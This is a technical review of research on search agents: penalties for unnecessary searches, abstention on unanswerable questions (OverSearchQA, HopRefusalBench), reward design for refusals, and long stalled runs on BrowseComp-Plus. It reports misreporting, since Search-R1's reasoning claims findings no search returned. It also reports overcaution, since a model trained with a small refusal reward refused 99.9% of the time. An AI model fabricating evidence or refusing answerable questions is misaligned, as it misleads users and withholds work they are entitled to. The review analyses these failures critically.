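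The largest gap between SAAS and HiPRAG at 7B is on Natural Questions, where SAAS scores 47.8% and HiPRAG 56.0%. Searching less lowered SAAS's accuracy by only about half a point, since the GRPO agent searched three times as often on those questions and scored 48.3%. Most of the gap must come from other differences in training. One possible cause is HiPRAG's reward, which accepts any answer containing the reference and may teach its agent to write longer answers that a judge marks more generously.

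The real losses are on multi-hop questions:

| Collection | GRPO accuracy | SAAS accuracy | GRPO searches | SAAS searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 57.6 | 53.6 | 3.02 | 0.96 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.2 | 45.9 | 3.86 | 1.18 |
| MuSiQue | 25.3 | 22.6 | 3.63 | 1.30 |

Tang and colleagues' claim that SAAS reduces searches without compromising accuracy is too strong for these three collections. An agent that averages about one search on questions that need several documents is probably stopping too soon on some of them.

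To some extent, the reward encourages this. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, an extra search increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5% in relative terms, ignoring GRPO's rescaling. That is about 3 percentage points for an agent that is right 58% of the time. On HotpotQA, SAAS made about two fewer searches per question and lost 4 points of accuracy, or 2 points per search. Someone who cares more about accuracy could set a lower penalty. Tang and colleagues didn't report results for other penalties, so it's unclear how much accuracy this would recover.

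A smaller reduction in tool use may not lower accuracy. Like SAAS, *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) combines attempts without tools with penalties that depend on the difficulty of the question. SAAS made 67% fewer searches, while this paper's 7B agent made 18% fewer tool calls than a GRPO agent. The 7B agent's average score across nine benchmarks was 7.27% higher than the GRPO agent's.

### Which searches disappeared

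On questions that the 7B model could answer from memory, the GRPO agent searched every time and SAAS searched 45.9% of the time. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on successful attempts both with and without search, also lowered the search rate, to 52.5%, without a search penalty.

The evidence on redundant searches is weaker. Tang and colleagues report that the share of redundant searches fell from 15.4% to 6.3%, but this measure differs from the one used for their training curve. The model answers each query without seeing the search results, and the search counts as redundant if that answer agrees with the retrieved documents. This detects searches for things the model already knew, but an agent could look up the same obscure fact three times without any of those searches counting as redundant. The drop in total searches is better evidence that SAAS stops sooner, but it doesn't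 show how many of the eliminated searches were useless.

*KnowGPO* (2026), which trains search agents differently, tests more directly whether an agent stops at the right time. Its agent averaged 9.83 search turns on questions that only it solved, 10.36 on questions that only a GRPO agent solved, and 10.85 on questions that neither solved. The paper takes this as a sign that the agent keeps searching when evidence is scarce. But the differences are small, and any agent that stops when it finds an answer will tend to take fewer turns when it succeeds than when it fails.

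### What the ablations support

Tang and colleagues removed parts of SAAS from the 3B agent:

| Version | Accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.8 | 1.13 |
| Penalties from the start | 40.9 | 0.95 |
| Classes fixed before training | 42.8 | 1.07 |
| One right attempt without search is enough for "no search needed" | 43.1 | 1.05 |

Starting the penalties immediately did the most harm, lowering accuracy by almost five points while saving 0.18 searches. This fits the explanation that an agent has to learn to use search before it can learn when to skip it. Fixing the classes before training lowered accuracy by three points, as one would expect if the boundary moves during training.

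The results for stricter thresholds are harder to explain. Requiring three or four correct attempts without search leaves more questions undetermined, so fewer searches are penalized. Accuracy should then move towards the GRPO agent's 46.5%, but it fell to 43.7% and 43.0%. Tang and colleagues suggest that stricter thresholds make the classes less stable. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the drop, and if those amount to two or three points, the loss of accuracy from fixing the classes isn't well established either.

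### Sufficiency or luck

SAAS uses the shortest correct attempt to measure how much searching a question needs. But an attempt can be correct without finding enough evidence. The 2022 ReAct agent that answered the question about San Marco and About Time found neither board game, yet SAAS would have counted its run as a sufficient search.

Taking a minimum makes this worse because it selects the luckiest attempt. Suppose a question needs two searches, and an agent that stops after one guesses correctly a quarter of the time. If two of the four attempts stop after one search, there is a 44% chance that at least one of them is right. When that happens, the minimum drops to one, and the attempts that made both searches lose 0.05 each. SAAS requires two right attempts before it decides that a question needs no search, but a single right attempt can set the minimum.

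Even two right attempts are weak evidence that the agent knows the answer when there are few possible answers. An agent that knows nothing about a yes-or-no question has a 69% chance of guessing correctly at least twice in four attempts. SAAS would then penalise every search on that question. Its training data includes HotpotQA, which has some yes-or-no questions, so guessing may account for part of the accuracy lost there. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether the agent had found evidence for its answer in the shortest correct attempt, so the size of the problem is unknown.

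The shortest attempt also changes during training. Wang (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, had already proposed OTC, a method that rewards using fewer tools and cut tool calls by up to 68.3% with comparable accuracy. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, point out that OTC measures efficiency against the agent's own shortest correct attempt, so the standard tightens as the agent's attempts get shorter. When they trained a 27B model with OTC, its tool calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300. This didn't happen with their 4B and 9B models. SAAS has some protection against it because it doesn't penalize searches on undetermined questions.

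CARE-PO instead sets a budget for each question before training. A language model reduces a known successful trajectory to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget. The reward also penalizes the agent for failing to find required evidence, so a lucky guess earns less than a well-supported answer with the same number of calls. On GAIA, the 9B agent's score rose from 40.2% to 43.8% while its tool calls fell from 8.26 to 4.44 per question. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, its score fell from 75.8% to 70.4%, so a fixed budget can also make an agent search too little.

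Sun and colleagues look for the stopping point within a single attempt. During training, they have the agent answer after each search and penalise any searches after the first correct answer. A lucky guess can still set the stopping point too early, but only for that attempt. Their 7B agent scored 48.0% exact match, averaging 1.27 searches, against 46.8% and 2.36 searches for the Search-R1 base model in the same tests.

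*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) uses a stricter safeguard, giving an agent no credit if it answers before gathering any facts, even if the answer is right. This stops the agent from guessing, but also from answering from memory, which SAAS encourages.

For long searches, some researchers reward the agent for searching more. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a limited bonus for search effort because an agent may have to try several wordings before a search engine returns the right document. The agent gets the bonus only if its answer earns some credit, so it can't increase its reward by searching alone.

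## OverSearchQA: searching on questions that have no answer

The methods for training an agent to stop all assume that a question has an answer, either in the model's memory or in a document the agent could find. Some questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, have no answer that anyone can look up. For these, the agent should finish by declining to give a definite answer, which researchers call abstention.

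### A finish command that asks for an answer

*CaRT* (2025) describes an information-seeking agent that chooses between "continue" and "terminate", where terminating means reporting a final answer. An agent can still finish with "I don't know", since the finish command accepts any text. But the instructions usually ask for an answer, and Search-R1's training gives zero reward for a refusal, the same as for a wrong answer, so the agent loses nothing by guessing.

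The loop may therefore discourage the agent from abstaining, because when a search finds nothing useful, the obvious options are to search again or to guess. If this interpretation is right, a model with a search tool should abstain less than the same model without one, and should abstain more when given an explicit way to decline.

### 1,188 matched questions

The first prediction can be checked against OverSearchQA, a benchmark from Apple and Duke University that Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Half of its questions have no definite answer, for one of three reasons:

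| Class | Questions | Example without an answer | Answerable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 292 | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? |
| False premise | 384 | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? |
| Underspecified | 512 | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

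The researchers hand-picked the unanswerable questions from existing datasets and matched them with answerable questions of similar meaning and length. Without this matching, agents might search more on the unanswerable questions just because they were longer or covered harder subjects. About half of the answerable questions come from general collections such as HotpotQA, so those matches are looser than the examples here.

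Nine models answered the questions with and without search. They ranged from Llama-3.2-3B to large open models such as Kimi-K2, and included o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The models could search up to ten times. For each search, the same kind of E5 retriever that Search-R1 used returned three passages from an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. Asking for clarification or correcting a false premise counted as abstaining, and giving both capitals for Georgia could also count. The judge agreed with a human on 84 of 100 responses.

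Most runs used far fewer than ten searches. Six of the models averaged 0.62 searches on questions they handled correctly. Xie and colleagues then removed searches from the end of each run to see how many the model had needed, and found an average of 0.36. They describe this as 70% over-searching, which is accurate but amounts to about one unneeded search for every four questions.

### How much abstention falls

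Xie and colleagues report that, in relative terms, search improved answer accuracy by 24.0% and reduced abstention accuracy by 12.8%. Answer accuracy on the answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, and abstention accuracy on the unanswerable ones fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. The printed 54.7% is slightly too high. The nine models' overall scores average 53.6%, which makes the drop 5.9 points.

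More than half of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without search it got only 35% of the answerable questions right, so it may have abstained often because it knew little, not because it recognised what was wrong with the questions. The other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, a loss of 2.5 points, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. These are the averages for those eight models by class:

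| Class | Answer accuracy, no search | Answer accuracy, search | Abstention, no search | Abstention, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 43.6 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| False premise | 54.2 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 64.1 |
| Underspecified | 76.4 | 83.6 | 27.1 | 23.2 |

Search barely changed abstention on questions with unknown answers, but lowered it by about four points in the other two classes. The models did badly on underspecified questions with or without search.

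This weakly supports the first prediction. The judge's instructions may also account for some of the loss. Their general rule accepts "I am not sure" as abstaining, but their separate rule for search requires the agent to stop searching and state that the question is fundamentally unanswerable.

Newer models show a larger drop on harder questions. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 multi-hop questions, each with one of the same three flaws. One question asks for the most valuable sports team in the league where Bo Jackson currently plays, though he retired in the 1990s. Kimi-K2.5 pointed this out without search, but after seven searches it treated his role as an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox as current team membership and answered the question.

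On average, ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, declined for the right reason on 33% of all questions without search and 23% with it. Nine of the ten did worse with search. In 31% of the search runs, the agent used all eight permitted searches and never gave a response, which counted as a failure. Among the finished runs, about 33% were correct refusals, the same as without search. This suggests that failing to finish lowered the average more than being misled into answering, although the comparison is imperfect because the unfinished runs may have involved different kinds of questions.

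### Tokens per correctness

To measure what the extra searching costs, Xie and colleagues define tokens per correctness (TPC):

$$\mathrm{TPC}=\frac{\sum_q\left(g_q+0.25\,x_q+500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, the model generates $g_q$ tokens, reads $x_q$ input tokens and makes $s_q$ searches. A correct response is a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one. Here is an invented set of four questions:

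| Question | Generated | Input | Searches | Cost | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country of Georgia | 100 | 400 | 0 | 200 | Yes |
| Number of tiger cubs | 200 | 1,200 | 1 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Capital of Georgia | 200 | 1,200 | 1 | 1,000 | No, picks one |
| Winner of the 2030 World Cup | 600 | 4,000 | 3 | 3,100 | No, guesses |

The total cost is 5,300 and two responses are correct, so TPC is 2,650. If the agent had declined the last two questions immediately, at a cost of 200 each, the total would be 1,600 for four correct responses, and TPC would be 400. Abstaining here lowers TPC both by avoiding searches and by adding correct responses.

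The weight of 0.25 follows from GPT-4o-mini's prices, since an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token. The weight of 500 is too low for the prices given. At \$5 per 1,000 searches, one search costs half a cent, the same as about 8,300 output tokens at \$0.60 per million. With a weight of 8,300, the example's TPC would be about 22,200 instead of 2,650. So the published averages, 382 without search and 765 with it, understate how much search adds to the cost at these prices.

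### More searches and more reasoning

The first search brings most of the benefit. Xie and colleagues gave o4-mini its built-in search tool and raised the maximum number of search turns from 0 to 19. Answer accuracy rose sharply with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off, while abstention accuracy fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. The average of the two was 57.4% without search, 60.9% with up to three turns and 60.1% with up to 19. TPC rose from 722 to 4,661 and then to 9,120, so raising the limit from three turns to 19 nearly doubled TPC without improving the average.

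The evidence on reasoning effort is weaker. Going from low to high effort raised o4-mini's answer accuracy from 74.1% to 74.6% and lowered abstention from 46.6% to 45.4%. Xie and colleagues treat this as a consistent trade-off, but with 594 questions of each kind, differences this small could be due to chance. TPC clearly increased, almost tripling from 517 to 1,492.

o4-mini-deep-research, a model designed for long investigations on the web, had the highest answer accuracy of the three OpenAI systems tested and the lowest abstention accuracy. Its TPC was about 38,900, 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search. The two systems differ in their models as well as in their use of search, so search doesn't explain the whole gap.

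### Evidence that there is no answer

Searching can lead a model to answer a question it would otherwise decline. Kimi-K2 was asked for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis. Without search, it said that no one had ever confirmed a location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania that some people have linked to the legend.

A search engine returns the closest passages it has, even if none of them answers the question. Reference works also seldom record that something is unknown. Xie and colleagues used a language model to label the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions, and only 13% to 22% of the passages contained any sign that the question was flawed or unanswerable. The models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when every passage for a question contained such a sign, and 16% to 20% of the time when none did.

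Such a passage gives the agent a reason to stop, whereas after irrelevant passages a better query might still find the right document. But the size of the gap may be misleading, since famous puzzles like Atlantis are easy to recognise and also likely to have pages explaining that nobody knows the answer. In a more direct test, the researchers added ten generated documents for each question, explaining why the information was unavailable. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search engine rarely ranked these documents highly.

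Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, put the message in the search result itself. They removed the relevant articles from a Wikipedia index, so the questions still had answers, but the index didn't contain them. The search tool then returned either five irrelevant passages, as usual, or a short notice that it had found no reliable results. On average, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 24% of the questions when they received the passages and 84% when they received the notice.

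These agents rarely declined to answer, even though their instructions told them to finish with "unknown" if they couldn't. They mostly ignored this option until the tool reported that the search had failed. An extra instruction to answer "unknown" when the results contained no supporting evidence raised the abstention rate to only 32%.

The notice didn't get every agent to abstain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained only about 3% of the time and otherwise answered mostly from memory. They were right on 39% of the questions, so abstaining wouldn't always have been better. Search-R1, which ran with its own prompt, abstained less than 1% of the time. In 72% of its wrong runs, its reasoning described findings that no search had returned. In one run it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius" after receiving four notices and no passages.

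The 84% figure also depends on a tool that always detects when the index lacks an answer. Chandradevan and colleagues tried a simple detector that used only the search engine's relevance scores and was set to give few false alarms. With Qwen3-8B, it raised abstention from 15% to 26% on Natural Questions and from 12% to 26% on HotpotQA.

### Telling the agent that it may decline

On OverSearchQA, changing the prompt helped much more than adding documents. These are the averages for six models with search:

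| Change | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Permission to reply "I don't know" | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
| Permission and worked examples | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
| A separate check for answerability first | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |
| Added documents | 70.9 | 53.8 | 736 |

The permission to abstain is a few sentences warning the model that the question may be unanswerable and telling it, if so, to explain briefly and reply "I don't know". It raised abstention by 10 points and lowered answer accuracy by 1.5 points. Without search or any special prompt, the same six models abstained on 52.5% of the unanswerable questions, so the permission raised abstention by more than search had lowered it.

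This supports the second prediction but doesn't show that the search loop was the problem. Xie and colleagues didn't report how the models did with these prompts and no search tool, where the permission might have helped just as much. The worked examples also closely match the benchmark, with one for each of its three classes of question: the president in 2050, the capital of the moon and the weather in an unnamed place.

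### Rewarding the agent for declining

Researchers have also tried making "cannot answer" a separate outcome in training. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, first measured what happens when training doesn't reward that outcome. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a ReSearch agent trained from it, and told both to output "I DON'T KNOW" if they couldn't solve a question. On 80 multi-hop questions, the original model did so about 19% of the time and the trained agent about 4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that training weakened the model's awareness of its limits. But their accuracy figures imply that the trained agent gave 12 fewer refusals, 8 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, which many users would consider an improvement.

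Rewarding a model for declining to answer can easily make it decline too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for a refusal. When they trained a model this way from scratch with a refusal reward of just 0.05, it refused 99.9% of the time.

GRPO's rescaling probably contributed to this. Suppose four of five attempts at a question are wrong and the fifth is a refusal that gets a reward of 0.05. The refusal's advantage is +2 and each wrong answer's is −0.5. A reward of 0.5 for refusing would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Even a tiny reward can therefore push the model strongly towards refusing early in training, when many groups contain no right answer.

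Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward separately for each question. They estimate the probability $p$ that an earlier version of the agent answers correctly, and start from a refusal reward of

$$1-p^{\gamma}$$

where a smaller $\gamma$ encourages the agent to attempt more questions. With $\gamma=0.2$, declining earns 0.45 if the agent is right 5% of the time and 0.13 if it is right half the time. The reward then falls if the agent refuses more often than expected, and rises if it refuses less.

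They tested this on a 7B agent first trained on 5,000 successful search trajectories. Precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, rose to 66.2%, from 55.9% with the same training but no refusal reward. Accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 gave similar precision (64.9%) but lowered accuracy to 48.8%.

Liu and colleagues reward "I DON'T KNOW" only when none of the attempts at a question is right, and mostly withhold that reward until accuracy stops improving. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this lowered their 7B agent's accuracy by about one point and raised its precision by six points.

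Both groups tested their agents on ordinary multi-hop datasets, where every question has an answer, so "cannot answer" means that the agent couldn't find it. The refusals were mostly sensible by that standard, since an agent trained only to be correct also failed on about 77% of the questions that the 7B *BAPO* agent declined.

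## BrowseComp-Plus: agents that keep searching without progress

The agents trained to stop searching mostly answered questions that needed one to four searches. On harder questions, an agent may run dozens of searches, and most of these can turn up nothing new. Researchers study these long runs with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025, and BrowseComp-Plus, a version with its own fixed collection of documents.

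The questions ask for facts that are hard to find but easy to check. One asks for the assistant coach of the team that lost a football World Cup match between 2018 and 2023. The clues are match statistics, including five goals, 22 fouls, four yellow cards and 29 shots. The answer is Sergio Costa, who was with South Korea when it lost 3–2 to Ghana in 2022. Confirming the answer takes a minute or two, but a search for "22 fouls" returns lists of World Cup records.

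### How far the loop now reaches

Leading models answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions. In late 2025 MiniMax M2 scored 44.0.

| Model | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1 |
| LongCat-2.5 | 91.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 |

The first two scores, for Chinese models, come from LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, a page that collects developers' own results. The last four come from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. LongCat-2.5 is the closest of these models to a plain think, search and finish loop, since it had only a search tool and a tool for reading web pages. But it could use them for up to 1,024 rounds, and its program also had a step for verifying answers and a rule for discarding old context.

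Most questions probably don't need that many rounds. In August 2026 OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, ran Claude Opus 5 with a limit of 25 search turns, and the model scored 89.0%. The 90.8% in the table is within that score's margin of error.

BrowseComp uses the live web, which makes failures hard to diagnose. If an agent misses a document, the query may have been bad, or the search engine may not have had the document. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026) removes this doubt by giving every agent the same collection of about 100,000 documents. For each of its 830 questions, people have marked which documents are relevant. An average of 6.1 documents per question contain evidence, and 2.9 of those, called gold documents, contain enough to derive the answer.

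With a search engine that matches words, GPT-5 scored 55.9%, while Search-R1, which was trained on much easier questions, scored 3.86%. With a better search engine, GPT-5 scored 70.1% and made fewer searches. Wizwand's *Web-based Question Answering on BrowseComp-plus*, a table of published results, lists 78.4% for GPT-5 with a third engine in January 2026.

### Asking for an answer at every step

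Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, tested when agents could first have answered. At each step they branched off from the run and told the agent to answer from what it had found, or to reply "no candidate". The reply never entered the main run, which carried on as if nobody had asked. They also tracked recall, the share of a question's relevant documents found so far:

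$$R_t=\frac{|D_g\cap D_{1:t}|}{|D_g|}$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of relevant documents and $D_{1:t}$ is everything the agent has retrieved up to step $t$.

Seven agents ran for up to 100 steps each. Recall rose quickly and then levelled off for all of them. Four agents, including a plain ReAct loop running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, also came close to their final accuracy after several steps, so further searching added little. In one example from Soudani and colleagues, the right answer was available at step 8, but the agent didn't give it until step 23.

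The other three behaved differently. AgentCPM-Explore, which has 4 billion parameters, also reached its final accuracy early, but tended to stop once it had the right answer. GLM-4.7-Flash and Tongyi DeepResearch, which have 30 billion parameters each, kept getting more accurate. All three work in the same think, search and observe cycle as the ReAct agent, so the loop alone doesn't cause stalling. Whether an agent stalls depends on the model and its training.

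As runs went on, the agents retrieved fewer new documents and more that they had already seen. The 2022 ReAct agent often repeated a command word for word, but an agent can also get the same five documents back by rewording a query.

Soudani and colleagues knew the right answer, so they could see from the probe that the agent had it at step 8. The agent had only a candidate answer and may not yet have had a good reason to trust it.

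### Six agents with two tools

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same two tools. One searched the BrowseComp-Plus collection and returned five extracts, and the other opened a full document. Each run could last up to 128 turns or 150 minutes.

| Agent | Accuracy (%) | No final answer (%) | Searches (median) | Final context, thousand tokens (median) |
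|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 9.8 | 14 | 52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 16.5 | 22 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 0.7 | 21 | 72 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 19 | 66 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 38.0 | 30 | 84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 12.8 | 33 | 86 |

The most accurate agent searched least, and the least accurate searched most. The extra searching didn't necessarily make the answers worse, since an agent that can't find what it needs will keep looking. Liu, Zhu and colleagues think long searches are at least as much a symptom of failure as a cause.

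Depending on the agent, between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches added no new evidence. About half of the evidence the agents had collected after 25 searches came from the first five.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. This is an upper bound because it assumes that an agent that had found at least one gold document by then would still have answered correctly without the later searches. Four of the six agents had a median above 20 searches, so the limit would cut short at least half of their runs.

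They then divided the failures, including unfinished runs, into two types. In a retrieval gap, the agent never found a gold document. In a utilization gap, it found at least one but didn't give the right answer. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of failures for five of the agents and 48% for Kimi K2.6. In most of these runs the agent hadn't found any evidence, which suggests it was looking in the wrong place from the start.

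An agent can also pursue a wrong idea until it gives an answer. One question asks for a state bird, and one of its clues is that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took this to allow a state outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the remaining clues to fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 went through American states one by one until it reached Idaho and its state bird, the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 used 38 searches and Kimi K2.6 used 37.

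Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. Between 48% and 64% of the failed runs never found a gold document, so stopping those agents sooner would have saved money but not produced a right answer. They needed a better query, unlike the agent that had its answer at step 8 and needed to finish.

Comparing agents on the same question supports this. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others didn't. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

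The main pattern also appeared when four of the agents worked on 200 BrowseComp questions on the live web. GLM 5.1 again had the highest accuracy, at 64.0%, and made the fewest tool calls, about 65 per question. A language model had to judge what counted as evidence in this test, because nobody has marked the relevant pages across the whole web.

### How the context fills up

A search that finds nothing new still takes up space. In the setup that Liu, Zhu and colleagues used, each search returned five extracts of up to 512 tokens, so it could add

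$$5\times 512=2{,}560$$

tokens to the context, even if the agent had already seen all five. Thirty searches can add almost 77,000 tokens this way. That is close to what happened with Tongyi DeepResearch, whose median context of 84,000 tokens consisted of about 85% search extracts. Across the six agents, extracts took up 66% to 85% of the context and opened documents only 2% to 16%.

The model also has the whole context as its input each time it chooses an action. If every search adds $s$ tokens, the total input from search results over $n$ searches is

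$$s+2s+\ldots+ns=\frac{s\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

With $s=2{,}560$, that is about 1.2 million tokens for 30 searches and 4.7 million for 60. Developers can cut the cost by caching the unchanged part of the context, but the cached text still takes up space in the context window.

Tongyi DeepResearch failed to answer 38% of the questions, nearly always because its context overflowed. When it did answer, it was right 84.1% of the time. The other agents also did badly on the questions where its context overflowed, so these were harder than average. A larger context therefore wouldn't have brought its overall accuracy close to 84%.

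Many agents now remove or compress old text, which ReAct never did. *KARL* (2026), by Databricks AI Research, describes a search agent that summarises its own history when it gets too long. The summaries are part of its reinforcement learning, so the model also learns what to keep from the reward for a good final answer. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the model at the top of the BrowseComp table, scored 91.2 when its program compressed the context at 300,000 tokens. It scored 90.4 with a million-token context and no compression, so compression did not lower its score.

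Summaries lose details, and OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that forgets why a fix failed. A search agent has a similar problem if its summary leaves out failed queries. Gumaan's small models repeated a failed command more often when the program deleted all record of the attempt. In OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier contexts instead of relying on a summary.

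### Searching with the answer in hand

*KARL* trains GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, on questions like those in BrowseComp-Plus and on writing biomedical reports. In one run, the trained agent identified the right answer at step 7 and then made more than ten further searches.

This habit was worse in GLM 4.5 Air before the training. On a question with five clues, it tried to verify all five and reached its limit of 200 steps without answering. The trained agent couldn't confirm the last clue either, but it answered after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another.

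*KARL* defends the extra searches as "cautious grounded reasoning". This is reasonable, because several candidates may fit most of the clues, and an agent can tell them apart by checking the remaining clues. A confirmed answer is also more useful to a user than a lucky guess, but accuracy scores don't measure this difference.

But the checks seem to change few answers. If they often caught mistakes, accuracy would keep rising through the run, but it hardly did for four of the seven agents that Soudani and colleagues probed. Some wrong answers may have become right while some right ones became wrong, but even then the extra searches brought little net gain.

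*KARL* looks at 87 questions on which the base model and two trained versions always found every gold document:

| Model | Correct runs | Searches after the last gold document, in wrong runs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 53% | 134.0 |
| After one round of training | 64% | 95.6 |
| After two rounds | 71% | 56.5 |

In the runs it got wrong, GLM 4.5 Air made an average of 134 more searches after it had found all the documents it needed. Training cut these extra searches by more than half, and accuracy rose. But the training also made the model better at reading evidence, so it's unclear whether cutting the searches alone would have lowered accuracy.

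*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the two effects better. Forcing a trained 3B agent to search once more after it had decided to answer lowered exact match on HotpotQA from 40.2% to 38.1%, so the extra search did slightly more harm than good. Removing the agent's last search instead lowered exact match to 29.4%, so that search was often essential. However, this agent had learned when to stop and averaged only 2.4 searches on those questions, so the result may not carry over to runs of 30 or more.

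A very long search sometimes succeeds. On another of *KARL*'s questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up after 25 steps and concluded that the information wasn't available. GLM 4.5 Air used all 200 steps without producing the right answer, but the trained agent found it at step 155. A low fixed step limit would have stopped the trained agent before then. An agent needs some way to tell whether its next search is likely to find anything.

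### A controller that watches the search

Soudani and colleagues built a controller for this purpose. It runs alongside the agent and computes four signals after each search, without using the correct answer.

Document novelty is the share of the retrieved documents that the agent hasn't seen before:

$$\mathrm{Nov}_t=\frac{|D_t\setminus D_{1:t-1}|}{|D_t|}$$

where $D_t$ is the set of documents from the current search. If a search returns five documents and only one is new, novelty is $1/5=0.2$.

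Criteria coverage measures how much of the question the agent has dealt with. Each criterion $c$ in the question's list $C$ gets a weight of 1 if the evidence covers it fully, 0.5 if it covers it partly, and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_t=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}W(c,t)$$

With five clues, of which two are settled and one is partly settled, coverage is $2.5/5=0.5$.

The remaining signals compare texts by meaning. An embedding model turns each query into a list of numbers, $e_t$, and the user's question into another list, $e_x$. The cosine of two such lists is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing.

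$$\mathrm{Div}_t=1-\cos(e_t,e_{t-1}),\qquad \mathrm{Sim}_t=\cos(e_t,e_x)$$

Low diversity ($\mathrm{Div}_t$) means the agent is asking almost the same thing again. Very low similarity to the question ($\mathrm{Sim}_t$) suggests it has gone off topic.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads these signals and their recent history, then chooses whether to let the agent continue, intervene, or stop the search and make the agent answer. If it intervenes, another call to Claude criticises the search so far and writes a very different query, and the results go into the agent's context. The instructions give novelty the most weight but set no numerical thresholds. They say to stop only when novelty has been near zero for many searches and several interventions have failed.

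Here is how this worked on the World Cup question, with Tongyi DeepResearch as the agent:

| Search | New documents | Novelty | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "22 fouls", "3-2", "World Cup" | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | Continue |
| 2. The same, with "2022" added | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | Intervene |
| 3. Claude's query, naming Ghana and South Korea | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | – |
| 12. Was video review used in the match? | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | Intervene |
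| 16. Video review again | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | Stop |

All five documents from search 3 were relevant. By search 12 the agent had its answer and was trying to verify a clue about a video review, but its queries kept returning reports it had already seen. With the controller it finished after 16 steps, compared with 33 without it, and it gave the right answer both times.

The query that got the agent unstuck named the two teams. Claude had only the question and the agent's recent thoughts and queries, not the documents, so it may well have recognised the match from memory. If so, the agent got a hint from a stronger model as well as prompting to try something else.

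### What the controller changed

These are the BrowseComp-Plus results for all seven agents:

| Agent | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Searches without | Searches with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 11.7 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 23.0 | 26.4 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 30.5 | 29.7 | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 32.0 | 34.9 | 50.3 | 36.8 |
| ReAct | 35.7 | 39.1 | 35.3 | 25.4 |
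| Tongyi DeepResearch | 37.9 | 47.9 | 77.8 | 33.6 |
| WebWeaver | 47.8 | 51.3 | 75.0 | 50.7 |

On average, the controller saved 14 searches per question and raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. Tongyi DeepResearch accounts for much of these gains. For the other six agents, the controller saved an average of about 9 searches per question and raised accuracy by about 2 points. Soudani and colleagues estimate that the controller adds about 10% to the agent's own running time.

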